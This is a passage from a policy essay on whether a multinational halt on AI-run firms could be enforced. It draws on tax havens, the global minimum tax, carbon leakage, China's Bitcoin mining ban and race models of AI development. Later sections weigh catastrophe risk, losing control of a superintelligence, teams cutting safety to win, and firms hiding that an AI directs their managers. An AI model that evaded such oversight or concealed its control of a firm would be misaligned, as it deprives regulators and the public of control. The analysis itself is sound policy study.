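Studies of individual companies' accounts usually find much less profit shifting. According to World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment*, this is partly because they did not properly account for the many multinationals that shift all their profits.

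*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, the latest update by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, puts the total shifted to tax havens at $1,038 billion in 2023, or 34% of foreign profits, up from 4% in 1975. Governments lost the equivalent of about 8% of the corporate tax they collected. They still received most of the tax they would have collected without havens, because companies make most of their profits at home and much of the rest in other countries that aren't havens. The losses varied by country, and Britain's came to 23%.

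Machines and researchers moved much less than profits. Tørsløv and colleagues calculated that differences in equipment and buildings could explain at most 10% of the extra profitability of foreign firms in havens. In 2014, only 8% of the research staff in American multinationals' foreign subsidiaries worked in havens. A company's patents could belong to a subsidiary in Bermuda while the inventors worked in Germany.

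Companies may have left their factories in place partly because moving profits on paper was enough to lower their taxes. Tørsløv and colleagues warn that stricter enforcement against this practice might lead companies to move more machinery and buildings to low-tax countries.

### Why small countries become havens

A small country loses little by cutting its tax rate, because it has few profits of its own to tax. Suppose an island's own companies make $100 million a year. If the island cuts its tax rate from 25% to 5%, it loses $20 million, which it can recover by attracting $400 million of foreign profits. A country whose companies make $1 trillion would lose $200 billion from the same cut and would need $4 trillion of foreign profits to break even. That is about four times what the world's multinationals shift.

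Malta, Puerto Rico, Ireland and Luxembourg each got more than half of its corporate tax revenue from shifted profits in 2015. Laffitte (2024), in *The Market for Tax Havens*, traced the laws of 48 havens through the 20th century and found that becoming a haven raised a country's GDP per person. Havens also revised their laws in response to competition from other havens, much as LoPucki expected governments that sell company charters to do.

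Closing havens one at a time can make the remaining ones richer. Elsayyad and Konrad (2010), in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens*, show this with a model in which a high-tax country pays two havens to close. Suppose the country's residents have $100 million of investment income, which it taxes at 30%:

- Owners of $40 million never use havens.
- Owners of $10 million would use only haven A, and owners of another $10 million only haven B.
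- Owners of the last $40 million use whichever haven charges less.

While both havens are open, competition for the shared clients keeps fees down, and each haven earns $3 million on average. If A closes, B can charge its own clients and the shared ones the full 30%, and it earns $15 million.

A government that bought out the havens one at a time would therefore pay A $3 million and then B $15 million. That $18 million would use up all the extra tax from the $60 million that could no longer leave, so the government would have no reason to start. But if it offered each haven $3 million on condition that both accepted, it would pay only $6 million.

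The model leaves out threats, which governments often use instead of payments. The last haven might also attract so much hostility that staying open would not be worth it. But the problem could easily arise with an operating halt, since each country that stopped hosting AI-run firms would leave more of the business to the countries that kept hosting them.

### The end of much bank secrecy

Havens also helped individuals hide money, in banks that refused to tell foreign tax officials who their clients were. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began a campaign against this in 1998. Elsayyad and Konrad report that OECD countries and financial centers had signed only 100 agreements to exchange tax information by the spring of 2009. Under most of these agreements, a government had to ask about a particular person, so it had to already suspect that person.

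Automatic exchange removed that requirement. Under a standard the OECD published in 2014, banks report foreign residents' accounts to their own government every year, which passes the information to the account holders' home countries. More than 100 countries and territories now take part. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households still held wealth equal to about 10% of world GDP in havens, but that only about a quarter of it escaped tax. It estimated that this kind of evasion had fallen by about two-thirds from a decade earlier, when most of the wealth in havens went untaxed.

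The United States had started the change alone in 2010, when it passed a law threatening to withhold 30% of certain American payments to foreign banks that did not report their American clients. But it has never joined the OECD standard, so foreigners can still hide some money in America. People can also hide wealth in property, which the standard does not cover. World Finance's *The great offshore tax exodus* reports that some very rich people have turned to second passports, residence in low-tax countries and cryptocurrency-based finance.

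### A tax that other countries can collect

In a separate deal in 2021, more than 130 governments agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals' profits, wherever the companies book them. The tax covers groups with annual revenue above €750 million, and the European Union, Britain, Japan and many others began applying it in 2024.

A haven used to attract companies by giving up tax that they could then keep. Under the minimum tax, another government can collect that money. Suppose the parts maker is large enough for the rules to apply. Its subsidiary pays 5% on $80 million, which is 10 percentage points too little, so the company owes a top-up of $8 million. Three sets of governments can claim it in turn:

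1. The haven can collect the money through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can charge the parent company.
3. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect the money.

The company pays $12 million on those profits whichever government collects the top-up. A haven that refuses to charge 15% therefore gives revenue to another government without lowering the company's tax bill, and would do better to collect the money itself. The scheme can work even if some havens never agree to it.

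A 15% minimum tax does not end profit shifting, because the parts maker still saves $8 million by paying 15% in the haven instead of 25% at home. The actual rules also exempt a small return on local wages and equipment, which gives companies a reason to move some real activity to havens.

The first results are encouraging. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, an OECD study, compared multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it. The companies covered by the tax paid higher effective rates, and there was limited evidence that it affected their investment or employment, according to a news report carried by WDEZ. The OECD estimated that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts.

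Havens have gained revenue too. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect windfalls from the minimum tax, officially called Pillar Two, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026). Some people in Guernsey had feared that multinationals would leave, but the head of its treasury said fewer than 10% were relocating because of the increase. Companies had less reason to leave because they would often have owed the top-up anyway. John Vella of Oxford University cautioned that the longer-term effects would take a few more years to appear because companies were waiting to see how the rules worked. Governments could also start competing through subsidies and tax credits. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports that some companies are already restructuring to get around the rules.

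### The American exemption

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025, objecting that it gave other countries power over American income. His administration threatened to retaliate against countries that charged the top-ups, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. That June, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of the tax, on the grounds that American law already taxed their profits heavily enough. In January 2026 a wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted the arrangement, which they call "side-by-side".

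Since then, neither the headquarters rule nor the backstop for other countries has applied to groups with an American parent. These groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they book profits (EY, 2026). The United States was the only country with this status when the package came out, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

The exemption matters because American multinationals accounted for about half of all shifted profits in 2015. If an American company books profits in a haven without a domestic top-up tax, other countries can no longer use the minimum tax to collect the difference, and only the United States can, under its own minimum taxes. A haven could therefore gain again by offering low rates to American companies. Zorka Milin, who campaigns for corporate transparency, told the International Bar Association that the deal both weakened and preserved the tax.

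Some critics think the global agreement was unnecessary. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* argues that countries could have achieved similar results by taxing their own multinationals' foreign profits, as the United States did. Gidron and colleagues provide some support for this. After a 2017 law introduced measures against profit shifting, the share of foreign profits that American companies shifted fell from more than half in 2018 to 41% in 2023. The share for companies based elsewhere rose from 27% to 31%, so American companies account for the whole worldwide decline.

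However, the same law cut the American corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which also gave companies less reason to shift profits. The United States may have kept more profits at home partly by taxing them less. A government that ordered an operating halt could make a similar concession by allowing AI to run some kinds of company, but that would weaken the halt.

### Taxing a profit and stopping a factory

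An AI-run firm could shift its profits easily, because much of its value might lie in software. Multinationals already move algorithms, among other assets, to tax havens. If a government taxed AI-run firms heavily, many would probably book their profits elsewhere, unless something like the minimum tax stopped them.

Halting a firm is different from taxing its profit. A multinational's profit often has no obvious location, since people in several countries may have worked together on the software that earns it. But a factory has a physical location, so a halt that covered factories would still bind the parts maker after it sold its software to a Bermudan subsidiary. The trillion dollars in profit that multinationals shift each year is therefore poor evidence that so much business could escape an operating halt.

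The evidence from havens is less reassuring about management than about factories. Researchers mostly stayed in ordinary countries while their patents moved, but researchers have homes and families, and the parts maker's AI manager could move abroad far more easily. The history of profit shifting is a poor guide to how many firms would move their management this way.

A halt might also have to work better than a tax. Governments can tolerate losing 8% of their corporate tax revenue, and they can often collect unpaid tax years later. If 8% of AI-run firms escaped a halt, they might take customers from the firms that obeyed and grow until the halt had little effect. A later fine would not undo any serious harm they had done.

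The top-up rule has no exact equivalent for a halt. Germany can collect tax that Bermuda chooses not to collect, but German law cannot close a data center in Bermuda. The nearest substitute might be a charge on imports from AI-run firms, high enough to cancel the advantage of AI management. As with an import ban, customs officials would first have to identify those firms. Tax officials can start from a multinational's accounts, and banks can report who owns an account, but companies keep no comparable record of whether people or software make their decisions.

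The minimum tax also gives governments a financial reason to take part, because it brings money to the countries that enforce it, and now even to the havens. An operating halt would reduce output in most member countries and bring them no money, at least in the short run. Even so, the tax agreement survived only by exempting the companies of its most powerful opponent, the United States. The same exemption in an operating halt might leave out a large share of the world's AI-run firms, because so many of the leading AI developers and their business customers are American.

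### Ships under foreign flags

Shipping is a closer comparison in one respect, because governments regulate a working operation instead of a profit. Every merchant ship must be registered in a country, whose flag it flies and whose law applies on board. Some countries register foreign-owned ships for a fee, often with lower taxes and looser labour rules. Critics call these registries flags of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity, though most of the owners are elsewhere.

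A ship must follow the rules of the ports it visits, whatever flag it flies. Port officials can inspect a Liberian-flagged ship and detain it if it is unsafe. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, the United States passed a law in 1990 that required new oil tankers in its waters to have double hulls. Shipowners could change flags in a few days, but this did not exempt them from the law, because they had to enter American waters to deliver oil there. An international double-hull rule followed two years later.

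This power is much weaker over ships that don't need those ports. Hundreds of ageing tankers now carry Russian and Iranian oil despite Western sanctions. Many change flags often or fly false ones, and they deliver to buyers in countries that don't enforce the sanctions. An AI-run firm that moved abroad would be in a similar position if it found enough customers in countries without a halt.

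## What happens when regulated production can move abroad

To escape an operating halt that covered factories and data centers, a company would have to move its production abroad, not just its legal registration. Climate rules have given manufacturers a weaker reason to move production, and economists have measured how many did. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a closer precedent because it forced out a whole industry that ran on computers.

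### Measuring leakage

When a rule reduces an activity at home but increases it abroad, leakage is the increase divided by the reduction. If a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 million tonnes a year and causes emissions elsewhere to rise by 27 million tonnes, leakage is 27% and the world's emissions fall by 73 million tonnes. At 100% leakage, the tax only moves the emissions abroad. Leakage can exceed 100% if production moves to foreign factories that use dirtier fuel.

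A measure of leakage from an operating halt should count production under AI management. Suppose AI-run factories at home made 100 million brake parts a year before the halt. Afterwards, people run the same factories and make 70 million, while AI-run factories abroad increase their output by 30 million. Leakage is then 30%, even though the world makes as many brake parts as before.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) describes several ways leakage can happen without any factory moving. A steelmaker that pays for its carbon may lose customers to a foreign competitor that doesn't, or may build its next plant abroad. Companies that pay for carbon also burn less coal, which lowers the world price of coal and encourages other countries to burn more. But if paying for carbon leads companies to invent cleaner methods and foreign companies copy them,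 emissions fall abroad too.

The effect on fuel prices has a fairly close equivalent in AI. If a large country stopped AI from running its companies, those companies would need to rent less compute, and the price of renting it could fall worldwide. AI-run firms elsewhere would then have lower costs and could expand. The effect would be smaller if the country used the same chips for other work.

### Forecasts and results in Europe

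The European Union's emissions market, which opened in 2005, is the best-studied case. Power plants and large factories must hand over a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and can trade permits. Many economists expected such a system to drive some heavy industry out of Europe.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that used models to forecast leakage from carbon markets worldwide. The forecasts averaged 27% but ranged from -8% to 90%. Forecast leakage fell by about 5 percentage points for every extra 10% of the world's emissions that a market covered. In one model, leakage from European companies losing business to foreign rivals was 28% if Europe acted alone but only 3% if China joined. These are forecasts, but they give some support to the idea that a joint halt would work fairly well if only the largest producers took part.

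Studies of what companies did have mostly found much less leakage than the models predicted. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, of which 261 were subject to the EU carbon market. They found no sign that these companies shifted their emissions, even though companies that already operated in several regions should have found it easiest to do so. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change* found that the market cut regulated manufacturers' emissions by 14–16% with no detectable loss of business or outsourcing to unregulated firms. The manufacturers had invested in equipment that used less energy.

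Investment is the main exception. Chen and colleagues pooled the studies they considered reliable and found that carbon markets had no significant effect on international trade in goods or on emissions within multinationals, but that companies did set up more subsidiaries in places without a carbon price. The effect was larger in industries that rely less on heavy equipment and so have less to leave behind. But *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* (Wettengel, 2019) reports a study that found no such increase in investment outside the EU for most German companies in the EU carbon market.

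Investment could leave well before production does. A company with a working blast furnace has good reason to keep using it, but can build the next one wherever it likes. The brake-parts maker might keep its old factory under human managers and put its next one in a country that allowed AI to run it. A study done in the first few years would find little leakage, even if most new factories were going abroad.

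Electricity leaks more easily than steel because it can cross a border instantly. When several northeastern American states capped emissions from their power plants, they began importing more power from gas plants in neighbouring states. In one model, leakage from California's carbon market was 45%. A company can likewise buy AI management over the internet from a data center in another country, so a halt that only banned AI managers from running on domestic computers could leak very quickly.

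### The permits that Europe gave away

The European results are less reassuring than they look, because governments gave factories many of their permits for free. Suppose a steel plant emits a million tonnes a year and permits cost €20 per tonne. Buying them all would cost €20 million. If the plant gets 900,000 for free, it pays only €2 million, and it would usually lose the free permits if it closed. The free permits therefore work partly as a payment for staying. Chen and colleagues point out that most studies of trade cover the years when vulnerable industries had this protection.

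Governments gave away the permits partly because they feared leakage. According to *Carbon leakage and competitiveness*, the same fear led the EU to set a looser limit on emissions. Companies can therefore weaken a rule by threatening to leave, even if few of them would go. OpenAI tried something similar when the EU was drafting its AI Act.

Even without free permits, carbon pricing cost firms little compared with an operating halt. A permit often cost less than €15 in the years that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied, and they conclude only that modest differences in carbon prices don't cause leakage. An AI-run firm under a halt could not pay to keep its AI managers the way a steelmaker can pay to keep emitting. The European evidence would apply better to a milder rule, such as a tax on AI-run firms or a requirement that people approve the largest decisions.

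### What the Kyoto Protocol did to imports

Countries that accepted emissions limits under the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty imported more carbon, measured as the emissions from making imported goods, from countries that hadn't. The treaty set binding targets for 37 industrial countries but none for China or India. The United States refused to ratify it, arguing that the exemptions would put American companies at a disadvantage.

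*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) examined trade between 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. It estimated how much carbon dioxide the exporting country emitted to make each product, including emissions from producing the electricity and materials used. When a country had committed to emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol, its imports from a country without such a commitment contained about 8% more carbon than they would have without the treaty. The effect was clear in at least five of twelve industries, including metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood.

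The 8% measures the growth in imported carbon without dividing it by the fall in emissions at home, so it is not a leakage rate. China's exports were also booming in those years for reasons unrelated to climate policy. Aichele and Felbermayr controlled for changes in each country in each year, which should remove most of that effect, but they had to assume that countries with Kyoto targets adopted stricter policies.

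Carbon leakage can be seen as one case of the pollution haven effect, in which dirty industries grow in countries with weak environmental rules. Earlier research generally found that environmental rules influence trade and where companies locate. The studies of the EU carbon market found much smaller effects, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the details of the policy, above all how much it costs companies and what it gives them for staying.

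### A charge at the border

Since January 1, 2026, the EU has also charged importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods abroad. The charge covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, hydrogen, fertilizers and electricity, and the first price was €75.36 a tonne, according to S&P Global. The European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026) explains that the price follows the average in the EU's own permit auctions. (CBAM is the charge's official name, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism.)

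If an importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel whose production emitted 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the full charge at the first price would be about €151,000. For now the importer pays less, because the EU reduces the charge to allow for the free permits its own steelmakers still receive. A steelmaker that left Europe to avoid the carbon price would face much the same cost when it sold its steel to European customers.

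Nobody yet knows how well this works. Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism CBAM First Release of CBAM Certificate Price* gives September 30, 2027 as the deadline for importers to file their first declarations and hand over certificates, with a penalty of €100 for each tonne they fail to cover. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lowered leakage by about 8 percentage points but did not eliminate it. A charge on imports also doesn't help a European steelmaker that loses customers in Brazil.

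Under the scheme, the EU can apply a default value when an importer has no reliable figures for a product's emissions. A country that had halted AI-run firms could similarly treat foreign goods as the work of such a firm unless the supplier proved that people had made the main decisions. Customs officials would then not have to investigate every foreign factory, though a person might sign off on an AI's decisions only as a formality.

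### After wages stop mattering

In recent decades, wages gave many manufacturers a much stronger reason to move than environmental rules did. In the early 2000s, a factory worker in China cost less than a dollar an hour, compared with more than $20 in the United States. Container ships and lower tariffs had made it cheap to ship goods back to the countries the factories had left. Clothing and toy production was among the first to move because it required a lot of labor and the goods were easy to ship. Call centers followed when international calls became cheap.

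Automation could remove low wages as a reason to move production abroad. Suppose a brake part takes half an hour of labour and costs $2 to ship from abroad. If wages are $20 an hour at home and $1 abroad, moving saves $9.50 in wages, or $7.50 after shipping. If machines cut the labour to one minute, moving saves only about 32 cents in wages and still adds $2 in shipping. The company would do better to make the part near its customers.

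The parts maker would then have good reasons to stay close to the carmakers it supplies, because they keep few parts in stock and a shipment by sea can take weeks. But a factory just over the border might serve them almost as well as one at home. A country bordering an industrial state that refused to halt would therefore be more exposed to leakage than a remote island.

Electricity matters more to an automated factory than to one full of workers, but it would probably not decide where an AI-run firm rents its compute. Suppose a data center uses 100 megawatts all year, or 876,000 megawatt-hours. Moving to a country where power is $20 a megawatt-hour cheaper would save $17.5 million a year. If its chips cost $3 billion and last five years, that saving is about 3% of their $600 million annual cost. The operator would probably care more about how soon it could get chips and a reliable power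 connection.

When AI companies take over sites from Bitcoin miners, the power and land stay in use while the computers change. According to *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026), AI data centers now compete for the same electrical substations that once attracted miners, but the data centers have contracts with customers and need to run with fewer interruptions. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing.

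Even when wages don't affect where firms locate, a modest difference in law might not justify the cost of leaving customers and suppliers, but being ordered to halt operations probably would for many firms.

### China bans Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no central bank issues. People called miners run computers around the world that compete to solve a numerical puzzle by guessing. About every ten minutes, a winner adds a batch of transactions to the public record and receives new coins. A miner's chance of winning depends on their share of all the guesses.

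In June 2021 the Chinese government banned cryptocurrency mining. It did so to protect financial stability and save energy, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). The best record of what happened next comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group. It collects data from mining pools, which combine many miners' computers and share the winnings. The pools in its sample accounted for only about a third of the world's mining, so its figures for each country are estimates.

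China's share was already falling before the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that it fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%. So some of the growth abroad after June would probably have happened without the ban.

The ban immediately reduced mining worldwide. Total mining power fell by 38% in June, about the same as China's estimated share just before the crackdown, and reported mining in China dropped to almost zero in July and August. By the end of August, the United States had 35.4% of the world's mining, Kazakhstan 18.1% and Russia 11%, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021).

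Those shares exaggerate the migration, because every other country's share rises when China's falls to zero. But the actual amount of mining power in the United States also grew, by about 63% between June and August and another 66% by January 2022, according to figures in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). World mining power had almost fully recovered by December and reached a new record in February.

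By December, mining outside China had grown by nearly as much as mining inside it had shrunk, which would make leakage close to 100%. It is less certain how much of that growth the ban caused. The price of Bitcoin more than doubled between July and November, which gave people everywhere a reason to buy machines, and the Cambridge data don't show whether individual machines moved from one country to another.

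### Miners who stayed and miners who returned

China's reported share of Bitcoin mining jumped back to 22% in September 2021 and was still 21% in January 2022, second only to the United States. The Cambridge researchers thought such a large return within a month was physically unlikely, and concluded that many miners had probably kept operating covertly through the summer. If so, China's true share never fell to zero, and some of the mining that appeared to have moved abroad had stayed in China.

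Covert mining has continued in China. The country had 14% of the world's mining at the end of October 2025, according to the Reuters report. Philpot, who works for the mining company Luxor, estimates that China had 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, behind the United States with 36.7% and Russia with 17.2%.

Chinese mining may even have grown in absolute terms. Before the ban, China's 46% share of the world's mining power came to roughly 90 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). Philpot's estimate for 2026 is 115 exahashes per second. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods. Newer machines also make far more guesses with the same electricity, so the Chinese industry probably uses less electricity than it did. World mining power has grown several times over, to nearly 1,100 exahashes per second in late October, according to EconoTimes'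 *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026).

The ban partly succeeded for China, whose share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from nearly half to about an eighth. Philpot reports that enforcement in the western region of Xinjiang is still shrinking covert mining. But as a way to reduce mining worldwide, the ban failed within about six months. It may also have made mining dirtier. Chinese miners had moved to Sichuan province each rainy season to use its hydropower, and research cited by the Cambridge group suggests that Bitcoin's environmental footprint worsened after they left China.

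### AI-run firms compared with miners

Few industries are as easy to move as Bitcoin mining. Miners could load their machines onto trucks, and many did so twice a year. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% during the rainy season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%. The machines in an AI data center would take longer to move because they are heavier and depend on elaborate cooling and networks. But an AI-run firm that rents its compute can leave those machines behind, so its management can move more easily than a mining company, although its factory would be much harder to move than mining machines.

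Miners also had no customers to lose. The Bitcoin network pays miners regardless of country, and it pays out about the same number of coins however many take part. When 38% of the mining power disappeared, a remaining miner with 1% of the old total had 1.6% of what was left (1 ÷ 0.62), and its income in coins rose by about 61%. The ban therefore made it more profitable for miners everywhere else to expand.

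Ordinary markets have a weaker version of this effect. If the parts maker closed, carmakers would order more from its rivals, but they might also pay higher prices or buy fewer parts, and some would take months to approve a new supplier. Fewer of these constraints would apply to an online trading company. Leakage from an operating halt could therefore be close to the Bitcoin figure for firms that deal only in software and money, and nearer to the European carbon results for heavy manufacturers, at least until they built their next factories.

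The miners took their chips with them, and China did not stop them. An AI-run firm that left without its chips would have to find others abroad, which could be a serious obstacle because AI chips have far fewer suppliers than most industrial equipment.

AI-run firms might find it easier to operate secretly than miners did. Miners have to hide machines that use a lot of electricity. The parts maker could run its factory openly and hide only that its human managers followed an AI's instructions. If China still has an eighth of the world's mining five years after banning it, an operating halt would probably leave some AI-run firms operating at home, as well as others abroad.

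Other countries accepted the miners, though not always for long. The Cambridge researchers suggest that cheap power and favourable laws drew them to American states such as Georgia and Kentucky. Russia had plenty of energy and a border with China, but its mining fell in the months after August 2021, perhaps because its central bank was lobbying to outlaw the industry. Kazakhstan welcomed miners until repeated power cuts in late 2021. It then raised their taxes and began closing unregistered mines, and by 2026 it had dropped out of the top ten mining countries.

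AI-run firms would use power too, but they could offer a host country much more than miners did, including cheap goods and exports. They might also alarm its government more. Venezuela has kept the benefits of mining while forbidding it to others. It reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet estimated mining there grew by 20% between the second and third quarters. Someone who wrote a report on the country told Philpot that the state does most of the mining.

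China's ban is least useful as a guide to what a determined state could achieve abroad. Beijing wanted mining out of its own financial system and power grid, but it did not try to stop it elsewhere by pursuing the miners who left or pressing Kazakhstan to turn them away. It had more success when it cared about a company that had moved, as with Manus. A government that feared AI-run firms anywhere in the world would have reason to go further than China did in 2021, and the speed of the miners' recovery suggests it would have only a few months to start.

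## When a state gains by refusing to join a halt

Kazakhstan gained from China's ban on Bitcoin mining by taking in business that China had expelled. A government that refused to join a halt on AI might gain in the same way, but it would also suffer from any catastrophe that AI caused, even one that began abroad. Refusing would benefit that government only if the gain outweighed the danger.

### A model of two states

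The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Two equally strong states each decide whether to halt or continue. If both halt, each scores 0. A state that continues gains G, the extra wealth that AI brings it. If its rival halts, it also gains A, the trade and power it takes from the rival, and the rival loses A. Continuing might cause a catastrophe, in which each state loses D, whichever state caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is p₁ if one state continues and p₂ if both do.

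If a state expects its rival to halt, it can halt too and score 0, or continue and score G + A − p₁D. It does better by continuing if:

G + A > p₁D

If it expects its rival to continue, it can halt and score −A − p₁D, or continue and score G − p₂D. It does better by continuing if:

G + A > (p₂ − p₁)D

The left side is the same in both rules, because continuing always earns G and either wins A or avoids losing it. The right side is the expected harm from the extra risk that the state's own decision creates. A state that breaks a halt its rival is keeping creates the whole risk, while a state that joins a race already under way only adds to it. A government could therefore be willing to keep a joint halt but unwilling to halt alone, without being inconsistent.

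### Temptation and trust

Suppose G is 10, A is 20 and D is 200, so continuing always gains a state 30 before it counts the risk. The table gives one state's score at three levels of danger.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both halt | It continues alone | It halts alone | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% if one continues, 8% if both do | 0 | 20 | −30 | −6 |
| 20% if one continues, 25% if both do | 0 | −10 | −60 | −40 |
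| 20% if one continues, 40% if both do | 0 | −10 | −60 | −70 |

At 5% and 8%, a state does better by continuing, whether or not its rival halts. So both continue and score −6, although both would score 0 if they halted. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw in the slowdown debate. A promise to halt is worth little here, because each state gains by breaking it.

At 20% and 25%, a state that continues alone loses 10, so it would rather halt if it were sure its rival would. But if the rival continues, the state loses 60 by halting and 40 by continuing. It is therefore stable for both states to halt or for both to continue, and which happens depends on whether they trust each other to halt. With these numbers, a state should halt only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to halt.

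At 20% and 40%, a state does best by halting whatever its rival does, so a unilateral halt makes sense. The state that halts still scores −60 if the rival, against its own interest, continues.

The last two rows differ only in how much danger the second state adds. If each state's AI had an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 36%, just enough to make halting best in every case. But if only the first superintelligence mattered, because it could stop any other from appearing, a second project would add danger only by making both states hurry.

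### How much faster an AI economy might grow

The sizes of G and A depend largely on growth. Suppose two economies start at equal size and one grows 2% a year under a halt. After five years, the other will be 1.46 times as large as the halted one if it grows 10% a year, and 3.36 times as large if it grows 30% a year. A state that far ahead could outspend its rival on almost anything, including weapons.

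Those high rates come from people in or close to the AI industry. According to Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. Moll and Imas, both economists, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but think its economic effects will take much longer. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable guess. At 5%, the continuing economy would be about 16% larger than the halted one after five years.

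Many forecasters expect less than that. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, covered academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

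The survey also described a scenario of rapid progress, in which robots could do every task in an autonomous factory by 2030. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, and their median forecast for annual growth in it was only 3.5%. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. After five years, the economy would be only about 5% larger. The economists answered before the leaps in AI's abilities in the summer of 2026, so they might give higher figures now.

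*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI's effect on overall American productivity growth still appeared small, and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

These forecasts cover AI in general, and a state that joined an operating halt would give up only the growth that comes from letting AI make the decisions. That growth might be small while AI managers are no better than the one in the Stockholm café, and much larger once they outperform people.

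A country that halted AI development would give up growth from future models but could still gain from existing ones. In an October 2026 *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists, reported by the Chinese business site Huxiu, 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade. Most G20 countries do not build leading models. A country that stopped building stronger models might therefore keep many of the benefits, while one that halted AI-run companies would lose them more directly.

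Faster growth also doesn't automatically give a state more power. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply the technology to gain wealth and influence, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. If so, A is smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues fear. But governments act on what they expect, and one that expected 30% growth would find a halt very hard to accept. In the model, if continuing gained a state 90 instead of 30, p₁ would have to exceed 45% before the state would keep a halt that its rival was keeping.

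### Races that nobody can leave

The best-known early model is more pessimistic because no team in it can stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, giving up more speed for more safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

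The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the model calls enmity. At zero enmity they don't care who wins, and at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose capability varies between teams by as much as safety can. The formulas then give these chances of disaster when no team knows how capable anyone is:

- Two teams with full enmity: 50%.
- Five teams with full enmity: 80%.
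- Two teams with half as much enmity: zero, because neither finds it worthwhile to cut safety at all.

If the two fully hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leading team that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

In this model, somebody always builds the AI, and a disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Both assumptions make racing more likely. A government that thought AI might kill everyone would presumably reject the second assumption.

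*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing companies and also finds that more competitors mean more danger, because each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Once there are enough companies, they continue even though building AGI has become a losing bet on average. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. The same reasoning applies to a state whose rival continues. In the example with risks of 20% and 25%, both states keep going and score −40 because stopping alone would score even lower.

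### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

In most models that allow states to hold back, a joint halt can be stable if the danger is great enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want America to race. They suppose that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that the race becomes more dangerous as the case for winning it gets stronger. Rivals would have reason to attack a superintelligence project before it finished. Losing control of something strong enough to defeat a great power would threaten its owner too, and even a controlled superintelligence could let a few people overthrow democracy at home.

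Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. The example above required a two-in-three chance, because a state that halted while its rival continued lost much more. How much trust a halt needs in practice depends on the real payoffs, which nobody has measured.

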